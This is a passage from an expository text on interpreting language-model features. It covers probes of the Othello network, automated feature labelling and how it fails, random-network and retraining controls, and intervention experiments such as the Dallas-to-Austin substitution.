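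To find out whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the 27 per cent for a network with random weights. A probe with an extra layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, got only 1.7 per cent wrong at best, compared with about 25 per cent for the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

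Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, and a linear probe classified the squares almost perfectly.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
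|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $m = 1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t = 1$ on black's turns and $-1$ on white's. The disc's colour is the product $mt$, which is $1$ for black and $-1$ for white. Suppose the network stores $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another. A linear probe can compute $am + bt$ for any weights $a$ and $b$. This gives $a+b$ and $-(a+b)$ for the two black cases, and $a-b$ and $-(a-b)$ for the two white cases. Each pair averages zero, so no threshold can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other. A nonlinear probe can handle the two players' turns separately and recover the colour.

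The size of the error also fits this explanation. About 53 per cent of squares in the data are empty, so a probe that identified the empty squares and assigned colours to the rest at random would be right about 76 per cent of the time. The linear black-and-white probes achieved close to that, so they may have learned which squares were occupied but very little about the colour of the pieces on them.

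The earlier finding of a nonlinear representation therefore depended partly on the labels the researchers chose. Labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" gives the same information as labelling them by colour to anyone who knows whose turn it is, so Harding's information criterion doesn't favour either set of labels. But "mine" and "yours" suit the task better. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network, unlike a human player, alternates between playing black and playing white. With "mine" and "yours", one rule for legal moves covers every turn, while colour labels require two. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

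Interventions give little reason to prefer one vocabulary over the other. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Li and colleagues' more complicated edits, made with a nonlinear probe, gave 0.12. The case for "mine" and "yours" therefore depends mostly on simplicity. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer these labels, but it is the kind of consideration Lewis used in addition to the evidence, not as part of it.

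The same network has other linear patterns that researchers would find only by looking for them specifically. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe for whether the latest move had flipped a square, and it worked well too. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven kinds of models trained on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and also supports the view that they learn the board.

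Even a nearly perfect probe doesn't show that every prediction depends on the property it detects. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so the network may sometimes use a simpler method.

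### From activating texts to a scored label

Guessing the right vocabulary for one small network took a year, and nobody could do this separately for the thousands of entries in an SAE dictionary. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues gave the job to another language model. Their procedure, which researchers later applied to SAE features, has four steps:

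1. Collect the texts on which the neuron or feature is most active.
2. Show them to a language model, with each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a language model only the resulting label and some other texts, and ask it to predict the activation of every token.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

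Suppose the model generates two labels for entry 4,071, "Paris" and "French city", and we test both on the phrase "trains from Paris to Lyon". The numbers are invented.

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted from "Paris" | Predicted from "French city" |
|---|---|---|---|
| trains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.85 for "Paris" and 0.94 for "French city", so the procedure chooses the second label. But suppose the entry represents Paris and its activation on "Lyon" is a mistake. The procedure would still choose "French city", because it counts every mismatch as an error in the label, which amounts to assuming that features never make mistakes. This is the disjunction problem again, and a better scoring formula wouldn't solve it.

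Today's pipelines keep the same division of labour but use easier tests. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes several. In *detection*, an evaluator model uses the label to predict which texts in a mixed set activate the feature. *Fuzzing* highlights some tokens in each text, and the evaluator judges whether they are the ones that match the label. In *clarity*, a model writes new texts from the label, and researchers run the subject model on them to see whether the feature activates.

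These tests catch different faults. The label "Eiffel Tower" would do badly on detection for entry 4,071 because it would miss most of the texts about Paris, while "places" would do badly on clarity because it would produce texts about Nairobi that don't activate the entry. A label that does well on both tests has at least about the right breadth. However, a language model usually both writes the labels and judges them, and the scores won't reveal a pattern that is missed at both steps.

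Boggust and colleagues also changed the language of the labels. English labels tend to be wordy, and two features that do the same thing often get different descriptions. *Semantic regexes* are labels in a small artificial language, which the researchers developed by looking through thousands of features by hand. It has three basic elements:

- A *symbol* matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
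- A *lexeme* matches the forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A *field* matches anything in a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

The elements can appear in sequence, as alternatives or as optional parts, and a label can restrict them to a context. For example, a label for colour words in political contexts would match the "Green" in "Green Party" but not the "green" in "green apple".

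On features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, semantic regexes were about as accurate as English labels. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that produce English labels. Boggust and colleagues also generated labels for the same feature from different random samples of its activating texts. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6 per cent of the time, and the English labels 12.2 per cent and 0 per cent. This is an improvement, but a different sample still produced a different label most of the time. Some of those labels may be equivalent, since the language allows several ways to describe the same pattern.

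In one study, 24 AI experts read labels and wrote phrases that they thought would or wouldn't activate the feature. On nine of the twelve features, they did at least as well with the semantic regex as with the English label. One English label described a feature that was active on "expected to" and similar phrases, and added that such phrases express anticipation. One participant therefore thought that a sentence merely mentioning "expected to" wouldn't activate the feature, but it activated the feature strongly. The label had attributed a meaning to the feature when the evidence showed only that it responded to certain wording.

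Short labels can also mislead. A feature labeled `[:field musician:]` responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could wrongly infer from the label that "guitarist" would activate it too.

### Coffee, coffins and Serbian

A feature's content depends heavily on whether it responds to a spelling, a word or a kind of thing, and labels often get this wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Some fit their labels well. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as the test sentences came closer to the topic. But in a later layer, a feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", and so also to "coffin". A "Morocco" feature responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".

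The likely reason is that people write about coffee much more often than about coffins. If all the top examples are about coffee, they give a labeling model no evidence that the feature responds to the string "coff" rather than to the topic. Distinguishing the two would require texts that contain "coff" but aren't about coffee, or texts about coffee that don't contain "coff", and the pipeline doesn't search for either.

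The paper reports other mismatches between labels and behaviour. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself, but active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but had different activation patterns. The paper also tested five coffee features from one layer on lists of ten terms written to suit each label, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for the one about cafés. After rescaling, only two of the five features were more active than the other four on their own list.

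These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such features are. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran a more systematic test using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert one script into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence have the same wording and meaning but different characters. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with reworded versions, and recorded which SAE features of Google's Gemma 3 27B were active at the end of each.

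Many features seem to respond to meaning. On average, 39 per cent of the features active on either an English sentence or a Russian rewording of it were active on both, compared with 13 per cent for unrelated sentences.

Karne then selected features that were active on both the English sentence and the Russian rewording, and whose labels described a topic or meaning rather than a spelling or a language. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often these features were inactive on those versions.

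| Version of the sentence | Inactive, layer 16 | Inactive, layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The comparison with English and Russian is somewhat biased against Serbian, because Karne chose features that were active on English and Russian sentences. This selection can't explain the gap between the two Serbian alphabets, since neither was used to choose the features. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web. The features still depended heavily on content, since they were inactive on unrelated sentences between 77 and 96 per cent of the time.

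Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label described the feature's top examples at least partly in 92 per cent of cases, so nearly all of these labels were acceptable by the standard that labeling pipelines use. But the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58 per cent of the sentences that the features had missed. In the other 42 per cent, the feature was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain the concept at all.

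The check was small and Karne did it alone, but it separates two problems. Some labels leave out part of what activates the feature. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In other cases, the label fits the sentence but the feature is inactive. An "Olympic athletes" feature responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Perhaps the feature represents Olympic athletes and the network failed to recognise one, or perhaps it represents something narrower that no short English phrase expresses. A functional account could treat this inactivity as an error, but the list of activating texts doesn't identify it as one.

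### Random networks and repeated training

A label that passes all these tests might still be weaker evidence about the trained model than it seems, because an untrained model's features can have good labels too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. When they ran an automatic labeling pipeline on the SAEs' features, the scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

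A network with random weights still turns different tokens into different activations, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that is active on "Paris", and a language model can label it correctly. The label accurately describes which inputs activate the feature. But the network was never trained and can't use the feature to do anything useful, so the feature represents nothing on an account that derives content from training.

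The Othello probes did much better on this control. The nonlinear probe was far less accurate on the random network than on the trained one, so its success depended on something the network had learned. Tracking an Othello board requires working out which discs each move flips, which random weights are very unlikely to do. A labeling pipeline does worse on the control because it accepts any feature with a describable pattern of activation, including a simple response to one token.

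The trained and random features may differ even though their average scores are similar. The trained network could have many more features for abstract topics while the random one mostly has features for single tokens, and both kinds might be easy to label. The result shows only that a high label score is poor evidence that training gave a feature its content.

The other control tests the SAE instead of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random initial weights. When SAEs with about 131,000 features were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

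So a second SAE might contain nothing close to entry 4,071. The label "Paris" could still be correct, since the direction exists in the activation space whether or not another SAE finds it. But we would have less reason to think that the direction is one of the units the model uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break up the activation space rather than as a complete list of the model's features. A lexicon built on such a dictionary might need about 131,000 labels for one run and about 92,000 new ones for the next.

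### Features without a good label

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability experts to judge the labels for a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had written a label for each feature. The experts also saw up to 20 activating texts per feature, drawn from across the range of activation strengths, not just the strongest. The experts classed between 45 and 51 per cent of the features as well explained, and another 43 to 46 per cent as "noisy activation", meaning that the texts had no coherent pattern. Most of the rest had a pattern that the labels had missed.

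These percentages are very rough. Each expert worked for about two hours and gave only 85 to 106 features a final category by hand. A classifier trained on those judgments sorted the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had categorized with help from a language model. On a measure that averages accuracy over the categories, where 1 is a perfect score, the experts' judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored only between 0.23 and 0.29. The reference set contained many difficult cases, so the classifier may have done better on ordinary features. Kim and colleagues think the results are good enough to show that noisy activation is the most common failure, but not to diagnose individual features.

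Replacing the experts with fixed cut-offs on the automatic scores put 58 per cent of the reference set's noisy features in the "well explained" category. A label can evidently pass the automatic tests even when a person reading the activating texts sees no pattern in them.

Kim and colleagues attribute noisy activation to the SAE. Other possible explanations are that the person reading the texts lacks the right concept or that there is nothing to describe.

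A feature can look noisy when the labeling model lacks a word for it. In the Othello network, the direction for "the disc on E6 is mine" is active when E6 holds a black disc on black's turn or a white disc on white's turn. A labeling model that could only describe squares as black, white or empty would find no pattern in these positions, although "mine" describes them exactly.

Sometimes the missing description is a formula. One of the main waves that the network uses to add modulo 113 is $\cos(2\pi \times 14a/113)$. If a feature followed this wave, the formula would describe its activation on every number. But someone who saw only its top five examples, 0, 8, 105, 16 and 97, would probably call the feature noise. The researchers found the formula by working out the network's algorithm.

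In other cases the SAE has divided the activations awkwardly. An expert in the DECODE study compared two features. The first was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and the second was active only on "state". Each label seemed fine separately, and the expert saw the problem only by comparing the features. The label "words beginning with *sta* except *state*" would be accurate, but the exception reflects how the SAE split the pattern more than anything the model represents. Features that mix many unrelated patterns are even harder to label. Boggust and colleagues report that semantic regexes for such features become long lists of alternatives, for example "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow. A different SAE might separate these into features with simple labels, or it might produce new awkward features.

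Some features may not represent anything. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* lists several that are active on more than 90 per cent of all tokens. One is labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" but is active on 96.67 per cent of tokens, nearly all of which must come from texts about other things. The label may accurately describe the feature's strongest activations. But if the feature represents climate change, almost all its activations are errors, and it is more plausible that the label is wrong. The feature might do something useful for the network, such as shifting all activations by a similar amount, without representing anything.

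Whether every feature should have a label depends on an assumption sometimes called the *strong feature hypothesis*. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each with a meaning that people can understand on its own. If this is true, a long enough lexicon would describe everything the network does. Finding many directions with clear meanings supports the weaker claim that networks represent *some* things this way.

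A system can behave as if it follows a rule that no part of it represents. In the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully described how the program played, but nothing in its code stated this aim. The habit came from many smaller rules working together. A network could have similar habits, and even a perfect dictionary of its features would not include them.

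Conversely, a feature can have a clear job without representing anything outside the network. Many computer programs use a counter to count how many times they have repeated a step. If a feature worked this way, it would matter to the network's computation, but it wouldn't represent anything in the sense that Williams and colleagues recommend, because it would carry information only about the network's own progress. A labeling model would receive texts on which the computation had reached, say, its third step, and those texts might have nothing else in common.

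## Evidence from changing a feature and observing the output

The texts that activate a feature show what triggers it, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Interventions can test this, as Harding's use criterion requires, and can also reveal effects that one would never guess from those texts.

### Suppression, substitution and steering

Take again the activation $h = (2, 1)$ and the direction $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$, along which $h$ extends 2 units. *Suppression* sets this value to zero, or sometimes below zero. *Substitution* gives the feature the value it has on another input. If a second input produces $h' = (1, 3)$, which extends 3 units along $\phi$, the new activation is

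$$h + (\phi^\top h' - \phi^\top h)\,\phi = (2, 1) + 1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8).$$

*Steering* adds the same amount of the direction for every input. Adding 5 units gives $(5, 5)$. In all three cases, the activation's component along $(0.8, -0.6)$ is still 1, so a feature whose direction is at right angles to the first feature's direction keeps its value.

Suppose entry 4,071 is active while the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". If suppressing the entry makes "Paris" much less likely, the model was relying on it for that answer. If steering with the entry makes the model mention the Seine in a recipe, the entry can produce that effect even in unrelated text.

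Substitution is usually the most demanding test, because the output has to change to a particular new answer. Suppose the model is about to name the river that runs through Paris, and we give the features labelled "Paris" and "Rome" the values they have on a sentence about Rome. If both labels are right, "Seine" should become "Tiber". Very few kinds of damage would make the model output "Tiber", though many could stop it from outputting "Seine".

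A feature can affect an answer about Paris without representing Paris. Some SAE entries are active on nearly every token, and suppressing one might make "Paris" less likely only because it pushes the activations out of their usual range. A question about Tokyo would reveal this, because that answer should get worse too. Even an effect specific to "Paris" may involve only the next word. If a feature also makes "Paris" more likely just before "Hilton", it may represent something closer to *the next word is "Paris"* than to the city.

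### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it might have learned from similar sentences that "Austin" is a likely continuation, without a step involving Texas.

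Lindsey and colleagues looked for the intermediate step by training a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's MLP layers. The transcoder has 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They substituted it for those layers to get a *replacement model*, whose steps are easier to trace. They then labelled its features from the texts that activate them, grouped related features by hand, and drew a graph showing which groups increase the activity of others. In the graph, the Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to activate a group that promotes the word "Austin".

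They then tested the graph by suppressing each group in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model continue with words that weren't names of capitals.

For the substitution, they ran the same text with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a matching group of California features. They then reran the Dallas text with the Texas features suppressed and the California features activated, and the model answered "Sacramento".

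This result is hard to explain as disruption alone. If the change had only made the model output a random state capital, the output would have been "Sacramento" about one time in fifty. The result also counts against a purely memorised link from Dallas to Austin, because changing the state features should not then have produced California's capital. The substitution is not conclusive by itself, since strongly activating California features might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that doesn't normally use its Texas features. The suppression results make that less likely. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show that the model always depends on its Texas features to output "Austin".

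The experiment also doesn't fully determine what the features represent. The California features came from a text whose correct answer was "Sacramento". They might represent California, or only *the state whose capital is Sacramento*, and both labels predict the same result. Activating the same features in a question about the state's largest city could distinguish the two labels, because only the first predicts "Los Angeles". Even that test wouldn't show whether the features represent the state itself or the way people write about it.

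The features belong to the replacement model, not directly to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The transcoder reproduces the original activations imperfectly, and the graph accounts for the difference with error terms that nobody can interpret. The graph also takes the original attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why information moved from one token to another. Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis and report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried.

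Their interventions reduce this problem because the researchers read the answer from the original model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a transcoder that misdescribed the original computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur. They add that some of the problem remains because the researchers are still manipulating the transcoder's features. A different transcoder might divide the same activity differently and also predict "Sacramento".

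The procedure also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment. It holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features in those layers must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's final answer.

### From any country to its capital

The Texas experiment swaps one group of features for another. In an earlier paper, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested a change that should work for any country. They studied GPT2-Medium, a small model by current standards, as it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" after seeing one worked example.

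After each layer, they applied the model's own last step, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next word. In their example, the most likely word after layer 18 was "Poland". The MLP part of layer 19 then added a vector $o$ to the running total, and the most likely word became "Warsaw". If $x_{\text{Poland}}$ is an activation that decodes to "Poland", and $\to$ means "decodes to", then

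$$x_{\text{Poland}} + o \to \text{Warsaw}, \qquad x_{\text{China}} + o \to \text{Beijing}.$$

To test the second half, Merullo and colleagues used nonsense text that led the model to predict "China" without suggesting capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". They then replaced the output of the last six MLP layers with the vector from the Poland question.

Adding $o$ to the activations for different countries led to different cities, each related to its country in the same way. If $o$ represented only Warsaw, adding it to the activation for "China" should have made "Warsaw" more likely. The model's later processing therefore depends on where the new activation lies relative to the old one. Williams notes that some earlier experiments traced the effects of single activations but didn't test the relations between them, as support for a resemblance account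 requires. He also suggests that the model works out the step from France to Paris and repeats it from Poland, but this is speculative, as he acknowledges.

The vector made the correct capital the most likely word in only 21.3 per cent of cases, though on average it raised the capital from about tenth place to about third. In about 37 per cent of cases it had no real effect, and the country's name usually remained the most likely word. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had never firmly learned some of the capitals. Sometimes the model named an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. A similar vector that changes words to upper case produced the right word in 53.5 per cent of cases and had no effect in about 4 per cent.

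The capital vector also raised the correct capital for US states, from about 17th place to fourth. In many countries the capital is also the largest city, so success with countries can't easily distinguish *capital of* from *largest city in*. The two differ in many US states, such as California, where the capital is Sacramento and the largest city is Los Angeles, so the state results favour *capital of*. Comparing how far the vector raises the capital and the largest city would be a more direct test.

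Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other, such as a country and its capital. The mechanism also played little role when the prompt already contained the answer. The evidence therefore shows how one model recalls certain facts, but not that every difference between two activations represents a relation.

### One label for the input and another for the output

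In the examples so far, one label fitted both the feature's causes and its effects, but often the two need different labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is mainly active on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" alone explains what the feature does, but together they suggest that it helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

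Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to label a feature from its effects. *Vocabulary projection* takes the feature's direction $\phi$ and applies the model's last step to it as if it were a complete activation:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\phi).$$

One method applies LayerNorm to the feature's direction and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_U$ to get one score per word in the vocabulary. A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores. This takes a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores how the layers in between would process the feature. The other method, *token change*, includes those layers. It amplifies the feature on 32 short random texts, records which words' scores rise or fall the most, and gives those words to the labelling model.

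The researchers compared labels by testing each one against the feature's inputs and its outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the model containing the feature continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers amplified either the labelled feature or one of two random ones. A judge model then had to pick the set of continuations that matched the label, and a random guess would be right a third of the time.

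Labels written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels written from effects usually did better on the output test. The larger gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. For neurons in one version of Llama 3.1, labels from activating texts passed the input test 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for vocabulary projection and 74 per cent for token change. Combining the sources generally gave the best results on both tests. The words promoted by some supposedly dead SAE entries also suggested texts that did activate them.

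Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Input to Output* that even correct labels for a feature's input and output are incomplete without an account of how the two are connected. Their system, DAFI, is a language-model agent that can look up activating texts, test new ones and run interventions. For each feature, it must produce an input interpretation, an output interpretation and a *functional interpretation*, which states how the first leads to the second. In their example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten", and amplifying it promotes "cute" and "lovely". The functional interpretation is that cat-related text activates the feature, which then biases the model towards affectionate language.

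DAFI scores the three parts separately. The input score combines $A$, the share of texts inside the label's scope that activate the feature, with $B$, the share of similar texts outside it that don't:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

Suppose 9 out of 10 texts about cats activate the feature, and 8 out of 10 texts about dogs or lions leave it inactive. Then $S_{\text{in}} \approx 0.85$. The label "animals" would score lower because it also covers dogs and lions.

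For the output score, suppose amplifying the feature raises the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "sofa" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1.5. The label "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 units of increase, so it scores 0.83. "Words that describe animals" covers the same 5 units but also includes "fierce", whose score fell, so it loses $1.5/6 = 0.25$ and scores 0.58. For the functional part, a judge model rates how well the evidence supports the proposed connection from 1 to 5, and a rating of at least 4 passes.

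On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's input score was 91.4 per cent, compared with 78.3 for an earlier agent that used only inputs. Its output score was 66.7 per cent, compared with 27.8 for token change. Part of this advantage probably comes from the fact that DAFI can revise its answers in response to the same scores. When Liu and colleagues had a second judge model repeat the scoring, the two judges agreed on 80 per cent of pass decisions for the functional ratings and 87 per cent for the output scores. The functional ratings did correlate well with those of two human researchers on a sample of 40 features.

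Liu and colleagues then compared the input and output interpretations of 215 features for which both had passed. In 70.7 per cent of cases, the two did not express the same concept.

| Relation | Share | Active on | Amplification promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

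These shares depend on how finely one divides concepts, since tourism and Malibu could count as one topic. A language model also helped sort the cases. Still, a label based only on activating texts is often not enough to predict what a feature will do.

A functional interpretation describes a feature's role but not yet its content. The cat feature could represent cats, the suitability of affectionate words, or both. Smoke sets off a fire alarm, and the alarm makes people leave the building, but we'd normally say the alarm signals a fire, not people leaving. By the same reasoning, the feature represents cats, and promoting "cute" is what the model does with that information. This reasoning is less convincing for the feature that is active on "progress" and promotes British spellings. Supporters of either Neander or Millikan could use the evidence from DAFI, but it doesn't show which of them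 is right.

Output evidence can also help with the disjunction problem. Suppose a text about Lyon activates entry 4,071, and this makes the model more likely to say that the Seine runs through the city, although Lyon is on the Rhône and the Saône. The later layers are using the entry as they would for Paris, which suggests that it represents Paris and that its activation on Lyon was a mistake. If the activation only makes "France" and "French" more likely, *French city* fits better. This inference depends on judging errors by how later layers use the entry, as some functional accounts do, but it uses information that a list of activating texts doesn't contain.

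### Plural nouns and plural verbs

In English, "dogs" takes "are" and "dog" takes "is", even when other words come between the noun and the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used this rule to study features whose causes and effects are easy to check. They trained SAEs on the attention and MLP layers of Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and compared pairs of texts such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees".

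They read a feature's meaning from its place in the chain between the text and the next word. They first looked for features whose values hardly overlap between singular and plural texts. They then swapped each feature's value between the two texts and measured the change in the model's preference for singular verbs. For one pair of verbs, this preference is

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{is})}{P(\text{are})},$$

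which is positive when the model favours "is" and negative when it favours "are". They combined this measure over 367 verb pairs, giving less weight to unlikely verbs and penalising interventions that changed the model's output in other ways. The number of verbs matters for the label. With "is" and "are" alone, one could mistake a feature for sentences like "the dog is running" for a feature that represents number.

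Feature 134 of the first MLP layer tends to mark plural nouns. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set its value on "dogs" to its value on "dog", the model's preference shifted towards singular verbs. The change also affected a feature in the last attention layer that helps select plural verbs. The chain runs from a plural noun, through these two features, to a plural verb. The label "plural noun" explains feature 134's place in this chain, and the whole chain supports that label better than evidence from either end alone would.

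It was easier to make the model treat plural subjects as singular than the reverse, and the corresponding singular features had weaker effects. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model mainly marks plurals and treats an unmarked noun as singular. Two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results. If their inference is right, a low value of the plural feature indicates a singular noun, and someone looking for separate singular and plural features could be misled.

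Steering isn't enough on its own, because it can make a feature do something it doesn't normally do, as happened with another feature, number 961 in the fifth MLP layer. Setting it to a high value on the last word before the verb strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs, which suggested the label "choose a plural verb". But when the researchers left the model alone, the feature's value followed the grammatical number of the noun inside the clause ("woman"), not that of the main subject ("dogs"). They concluded that the model doesn't use the feature to match the verb with the main subject in sentences of this kind.

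Solinsky and Pakhomov call their approach behaviourist. They hold that a feature gets its meaning from the pattern that connects texts with next words, and that a model's language can't refer to things in the world. Someone who rejects that view can still use their results, since the task gives little reason to look beyond grammar. "Scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is one pair, and a feature that helps choose the right verb has to follow the grammar. To find out whether some other feature represents *more than one thing*, we would need a task in which counting objects and following grammar lead to different answers.

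### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues argue that many interpretability papers make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level ladder, and illustrate it with a model that sometimes refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
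| Association | Do these activations go with refusal? | We can predict refusal from this layer | The layer computes or represents refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change refusal? | Changes here affect refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this case | It would work on other prompts |

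An automatically written label tested on activating texts belongs on the first level. The label "Paris" can predict when entry 4,071 is active, but it also implies that the model uses the entry to deal with Paris, and that claim requires second-level evidence. The Texas experiment provides second-level evidence for one text, which is not enough to conclude that the model always finds capitals this way.

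The third level, counterfactuals, is difficult in medicine because nobody can give a patient a drug and then go back and withhold it. Some counterfactuals about networks are easy to check, because a researcher can run a network again on the same text with one value changed. Knowing which change to make is harder. To test what would have happened if the model had represented the city as Rome instead of Paris, a researcher must first decide which features represent Paris and Rome.

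Joshi and colleagues say that labels and interventions can't determine a feature's meaning precisely, and that doing so requires evidence from the third level. Such evidence would probably not be enough, because some philosophical accounts also make content depend on training history or on what people use the model for. Their argument is more useful where it discusses *equivalence classes*, groups of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. For instance, if all the positive reviews in a dataset are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants, no experiment on those reviews will show whether a feature represents sentiment or topic. Adding negative film reviews could split the class, and the researcher can then say exactly which explanations remain.

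### Backups, side effects and rival labels

Suppressing a feature may not change a model's answer even when the model normally uses that feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on the activations at the end of such sentences and found fifteen features that were strongly selective for particular names. Suppressing one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. But with all fifteen suppressed together, the model was still correct on 98 per cent of prompts.

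The fifteen features accounted for only 31 per cent of the variation in the activations, so much other information about the names may have remained. A shortcut like the one from Dallas to Austin would have the same effect, since the model could reach the right answer without its Texas features. A feature may therefore represent something even if it isn't *necessary*.

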